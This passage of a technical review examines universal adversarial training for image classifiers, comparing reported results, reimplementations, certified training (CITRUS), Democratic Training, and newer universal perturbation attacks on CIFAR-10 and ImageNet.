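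Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that the best source model depends on the target model. On CIFAR-10, undefended sources reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 points more than the best defended source did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended source reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than undefended sources did. The defended source's degree of robustness made little difference. Making the source robust therefore does not always strengthen attacks, although a universally trained network may behave differently from the defended networks in that study.

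### How thorough the tests were

The group computed new universal perturbations against each defended network, with full access to its weights, because a defense can easily stop perturbations made for a different network. The group also ran the older DeepFool-based attack against the defended CIFAR-10 network, which kept 93.29% accuracy. This is only 0.2 points below its clean accuracy, so the second attack adds little evidence. The defended AlexNet also resisted both attacks, but the paper gives its final accuracies for only one of them.

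The main attack closely resembles the one used in training, since both follow the sign of the gradient of the average loss. It takes smaller steps and caps the loss, so it is a somewhat independent test. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, warns that testing with the training attack tends to overestimate robustness, and recommends adding attacks that don't use gradients. Gradient-based attacks can fail on a network that is no more robust but has uninformative gradients, a problem known as gradient masking.

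The per-instance results give some evidence against gradient masking. Against the universally trained network, PGD is stronger than single-step FGSM, and attacks with full access to the network are much stronger than transferred ones. Gradient masking often reverses these orderings. The paper doesn't report the corresponding transfer test for universal attacks, which would add a universal perturbation computed on another network to the defended network's images.

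The guide also recommends doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and raising ε until the network does no better than guessing. The paper plots AlexNet's accuracy over 400 attack steps, but doesn't report a run with twice as many. It also doesn't test the defended networks against universal perturbations larger than those they trained on. The preprint uses a larger bound, ε = 30, only to make per-instance perturbations visible in pictures. The results don't show whether protection fades gradually or fails abruptly just above the training bound.

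The paper reports no error ranges or repeated training runs for any defended result. Its five repetitions are of the attack on an undefended network. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of images alone, so the 0.2-point difference between sign and Adam updates is too small to be meaningful. The 13.7-point gap between the two versions on ImageNet is far too large for the choice of images to explain. Differences between training runs could account for some of it, but one run of each version isn't enough to tell how much.

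## What later tests and rival defenses found

Shafahi and colleagues did not release their code, so Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented the method and trained new networks with it in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*. Researchers who developed other defenses against universal perturbations have mostly compared their work with methods other than this one.

### An independent reimplementation

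Benz and colleagues used ε = 8 throughout. These are the results for their wide residual networks:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, under attack | Ten ImageNet classes, clean | Ten ImageNet classes, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% | 97.6% | 49.6% |
| Per-instance, 7-step PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
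| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Universal, one perturbation per class | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

In Benz and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the universally trained network's accuracy by 4.6 points. In the original experiments, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the alternating version and 7.4 for the simultaneous one. Benz and colleagues don't say which version they rebuilt. But they describe the method as adding no computation to ordinary training, and the pseudocode for their own variant takes both gradients from one pass, so they probably rebuilt the simultaneous version. If so, their network was more accurate under attack than the original, at 89.8% compared with 86.1%.

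Their attack may also have been weaker. They used a 2020 method, later known as DF-UAP, which averages gradients over minibatches as the Maryland attack does. It reduced their ordinary network's accuracy to 20.2%, while the Maryland attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.2%. The reimplementation therefore confirms that the defense works, but it doesn't establish how large the loss of accuracy under attack is.

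It also confirms that universal training beats PGD training under attack because its clean accuracy is higher. The attack lowered the PGD networks' accuracy by only 0.7 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Benz and colleagues call PGD training the least robust of the adversarial methods, but they rank by accuracy under attack, which is reduced by low clean accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy matters more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. There PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 21.4 points and universal training by 5.9, so the universally trained network was 12 points more accurate under attack, compared with 3.7 points on CIFAR-10.

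The ImageNet test is a weak substitute for the full dataset. It covers ten randomly chosen categories, such as beaver, palace and banana, which are much easier to tell apart than a thousand. The attack was also fairly mild, because the ordinary network still classified half the images correctly. Ten categories supply only 500 standard validation images, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

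Even so, the test does not support the idea, suggested by the original ResNet-101 result, that the defense works better on larger networks. Universal training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 8.6 points and the smaller ResNet-18's by only 3.0. Their accuracies under attack were almost equal, at 81.3% and 80.2% respectively.

### One perturbation per class

Benz and colleagues also used a universal perturbation to attack an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and found that accuracy fell in every category except "bird".

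A likely reason is that a universal perturbation contains features of one class that overpower the image's own features. Mummadi and colleagues saw a similar effect on ImageNet, where an undefended network gave nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label. If a pattern makes a CIFAR-10 network label every image "bird", the network still classifies the birds correctly, so its accuracy is 10%.

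Training against such a pattern prepares the network better for some categories than for others. The universally trained ResNet-18 was noticeably weaker on birds, cats, deer and dogs than on the rest.

The remedy is to keep one perturbation for each class. The program adds to each training image the perturbation for its true class, then updates the weights and all the perturbations together. An attacker couldn't use these perturbations in the same way without knowing the true label of each new image, but they give the network a stronger attack to train against. Class-wise perturbations reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10% or less in every CIFAR-10 category.

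Class-wise training should help because the class-wise risk lies between the universal risk and the per-instance risk. Class-wise training therefore lowers a tighter upper bound on the universal risk than PGD training does.

A universal attack lowered the accuracy of the networks that Benz and colleagues trained this way by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on the ten ImageNet classes. Their accuracy under attack was 5.0 and 9.1 points higher than that of networks trained with a single perturbation. The paper also compares its 94.8% with the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues reported, but the two figures come from different attacks.

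In class-wise training, a network could learn to infer the label from the added pattern instead of the image. The 94.9% accuracy on clean images is evidence against this, because clean images carry no pattern.

On CIFAR-100 the gain under attack was only 2.2 points, half of it from higher clean accuracy. This may be because a minibatch of 128 images contains only one or two from each of the 100 classes, so each update of a pattern uses very little data. Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be missing from a minibatch that size.

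### Perturbations shared by groups of images

Mummadi and colleagues discussed universal adversarial training in their paper but did not test it. In their own method, shared adversarial training, each minibatch is a set of small groups, and all the images in a group share one perturbation:

1. Split the minibatch into groups of s images.
2. For each group, run a few PGD steps to find one pattern that raises the group's average loss.
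3. Add the pattern to every image in the group, and update the weights on the altered images.

With s = 1, this is per-instance adversarial training. As the groups grow, the perturbations come closer to universal ones, and the loss under attack moves down toward the universal risk:

per-instance risk = risk(1) ≥ risk(2) ≥ risk(4) ≥ … ≥ universal risk

The argument is again that two groups allowed separate patterns could always use the same one. The method computes new patterns for every minibatch, so it doesn't depend on an old perturbation staying effective as the weights change. This requires more computation. Benz and colleagues estimate 20 times as much as ordinary training, but counting backward passes gives a factor of five or six for the four or five PGD steps that Mummadi and colleagues used.

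Instead of fixing ε and measuring accuracy, Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which a universal perturbation causes 75% errors. They tested a wide residual network on 200 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε that causes 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| Shared, groups of 32, trained with ε = 2 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| Shared, groups of 32, trained with ε = 10 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
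| Per-instance, trained with ε = 4 | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Shared training tripled the required ε, to a size at which patterns are plainly visible, and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. But per-instance training raised the required ε nearly as much at a similar clean accuracy. The measurements are noisy. In one series of per-instance runs, raising the training bound from 6 to 8 to 10 lowered the required ε from 23.9 to 17.9 to 13.9, when it should have risen. Shared training did better at several levels of clean accuracy, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small on this dataset.

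These results can't be converted into the measure Shafahi and colleagues used. A required ε of 25.6 means only that accuracy stayed above 25% under every smaller perturbation the search tried. It doesn't give the accuracy at ε = 10, and a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller ε. The results show that a network trained against perturbations of one size can keep some resistance to much larger ones. Shafahi and colleagues did not test this for their own method.

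Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks for semantic segmentation, which here meant labeling every pixel in a street scene. The attacker tried to make the network output one chosen scene for every input image. The ε required for a universal perturbation was at most 19.9 for the ordinary network, 62.5 after per-instance training and 111.7 after shared training. Per-instance training ranked higher against per-instance perturbations, where the corresponding values were 11 after per-instance training and 5.9 after shared training.

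Their explanation is that a per-instance perturbation can add misleading features and erase real ones, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase features, because it has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen. Training against universal perturbations therefore teaches a network to ignore added features but does little to protect the real ones. The same explanation would fit the universally trained CIFAR-10 network, which also withstood universal attacks far better than per-instance ones.

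### Certified accuracy

Attacks can expose a network's failures but can't prove that it is safe. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the bound changes the label, and certified accuracy counts only the images for which it succeeds.

Interval bound propagation is a simple method of this kind. It replaces each pixel value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each value in the network could take. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

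Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide. Suppose two units in a network both copy an input that lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. This extra width can build up across many layers and make a proof impossible even when no harmful perturbation exists.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, used a more precise verifier, which still can't prove every true case. They compared their training method, CITRUS, with three others on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

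| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance, PGD | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.3% | 0.87% |
| Universal, one perturbation per class | 94.9% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

In their introduction, Xu and Singh give 35.62% for CITRUS instead of 39.88%. The lower number matches CITRUS's clean accuracy on another dataset, TinyImageNet, so it is probably a copying error.

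The scores near zero don't show that an attack succeeds. The PGD row has such a score, yet the PGD-trained network that Shafahi and colleagues tested kept 86.1% accuracy under universal attack and 45.8% under per-instance attack. Without a proof, a universally trained network's true accuracy under the worst universal perturbation could be anywhere from about 1% to the accuracy measured under the best known attack.

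Part of the gap comes from how Xu and Singh define the test. Checking one perturbation against the whole dataset is infeasible, so they take five images at a time and find the worst perturbation for each set. An attacker in this test could therefore use 2,000 different perturbations on the 10,000 test images. The result is a valid but very cautious lower bound on accuracy under a single perturbation. Because a universally trained network has weak resistance to per-instance attacks, it may actually do badly against an attacker who can change the perturbation every five images.

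Xu and Singh don't say which network they used for the two universal rows. They used a plain seven-layer network for CITRUS, while the clean accuracies in the other rows closely match published figures for wide residual networks. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between networks as well as training methods.

CITRUS relies on the fact that a universal perturbation must cause errors on several images. For each image in a batch of five, it finds a harmful perturbation and adds it to the other four. It then applies interval bounds to a small region around each result and trains the network to keep the correct label throughout that region. It never trains the network on an image with that image's own perturbation. When Xu and Singh added this training, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2% and certified accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

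The CITRUS network's accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed its clean accuracy of 63.1%, while universal training reached 86% to 92% in tests against actual attacks. CITRUS is the better choice only for someone who needs a guarantee and can accept a clean accuracy about 31 points lower. SABR, a certified method designed for per-instance perturbations, has a higher guarantee than CITRUS, at 41.6% on the same test, with a clean accuracy of 52.4%.

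### Repairing a finished network

The method in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) starts from a network that someone else has trained. It needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average.

The repair program relies on a change that universal perturbations cause in the network's inner layers. Sun and colleagues convert a layer's activations into proportions p that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few features dominate. They found that universal perturbations lower this entropy, especially in the last layers. The program therefore alters clean images, within a bound, to lower their entropy, and trains the network to label both the clean and the altered versions correctly. It never computes a universal perturbation, so it is closer to per-instance adversarial training with an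 unusual target.

The main tests used targeted attacks, which try to make the network give one chosen wrong label. Over seven networks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned six networks with other methods:

| Method | Targeted success rate | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
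| PGD, untargeted | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| PGD, targeted | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| Ten fixed universal perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |

TRADES, a well-known form of per-instance adversarial training, protected better than Democratic Training but reduced clean accuracy far more. The PGD results are surprisingly poor, given how well PGD-trained networks withstood universal attacks in the earlier experiments. The small amount of fine-tuning data may be the reason.

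Universal adversarial training is not among the baselines. The closest is fine-tuning on ten fixed perturbations, which don't change along with the network.

The 2.8% figure also overstates the protection, because it comes from perturbations computed for the networks before their repair. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues attacked six repaired networks with newly computed perturbations. The average success rate was then 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%, and average accuracy under attack was 48.6%. The repair still helps considerably, but an attacker with access to the new weights can make the attack more effective again. Shafahi and colleagues' main tests used this stricter method, with perturbations computed for the defended networks. The appendix test omits the network most like theirs, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10.

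Universal adversarial training was designed for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. Democratic Training is weaker against these attacks. It reduced the average fooling ratio from 90.7% to 30.0%, and VGG19's prediction still changed on 55.9% of images.

### Stronger attacks

Attacks have improved since 2018, so a defense that passed the original tests might fail newer ones. In DM-UAP, the 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, the adjustments to the weights and images make the correct label easier to recognize, so the perturbation has to overcome a harder target. The following fooling ratios are averages over five ordinary ImageNet networks, with the attacker having full access to each:

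| Images used to compute the perturbation | Maryland attack | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| 500 | 60.4% | 92.3% |

The Maryland attack is only about four points behind when it has plenty of images, so tests that relied on it are not badly out of date, but with few images it can make a network look much safer than it is. These gaps could differ on a network trained to resist universal perturbations.

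The only defenses Zhang and colleagues tested against DM-UAP clean up the image before an ordinary network classifies it. They did not test a universally trained network. After JPEG compression, DM-UAP had a fooling ratio of 80.1%, compared with 67.7% for the Maryland attack. After DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, the ratios were nearly equal, at 39.7% and 37.8%. The reimplementation by Benz and colleagues tests universal training against a newer attack, DF-UAP, but that attack is weaker than DM-UAP, with an average fooling ratio of 92.9% on the same five ordinary networks.

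Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, compared many loss functions under the same conditions. For untargeted attacks, a simple loss that measures how far the network's output scores move from those for the clean image worked best, outperforming cross-entropy. An attack using this loss would be a useful check on universally trained networks, since the perturbation used in their training is optimized with cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues also found that networks adversarially trained with a pixel-wise bound were more resistant to various universal attacks.

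Other researchers have made universal perturbations more practical. An attacker might put a transparent sticker on a camera lens, where the pattern could end up slightly rotated or faded. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, optimized patterns over many such changes. Of the copies randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees, 93.2% still worked as universal perturbations against an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with none for a standard pattern.

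A rotated pattern within the pixel-wise bound is also a universal perturbation, so a network that resists all universal perturbations within that bound would resist it too. But Xu and Singh limited the pattern's overall size rather than the change to each pixel, so it can alter some pixels by more than the 8 or 10 units that universal adversarial training prepares a network for.
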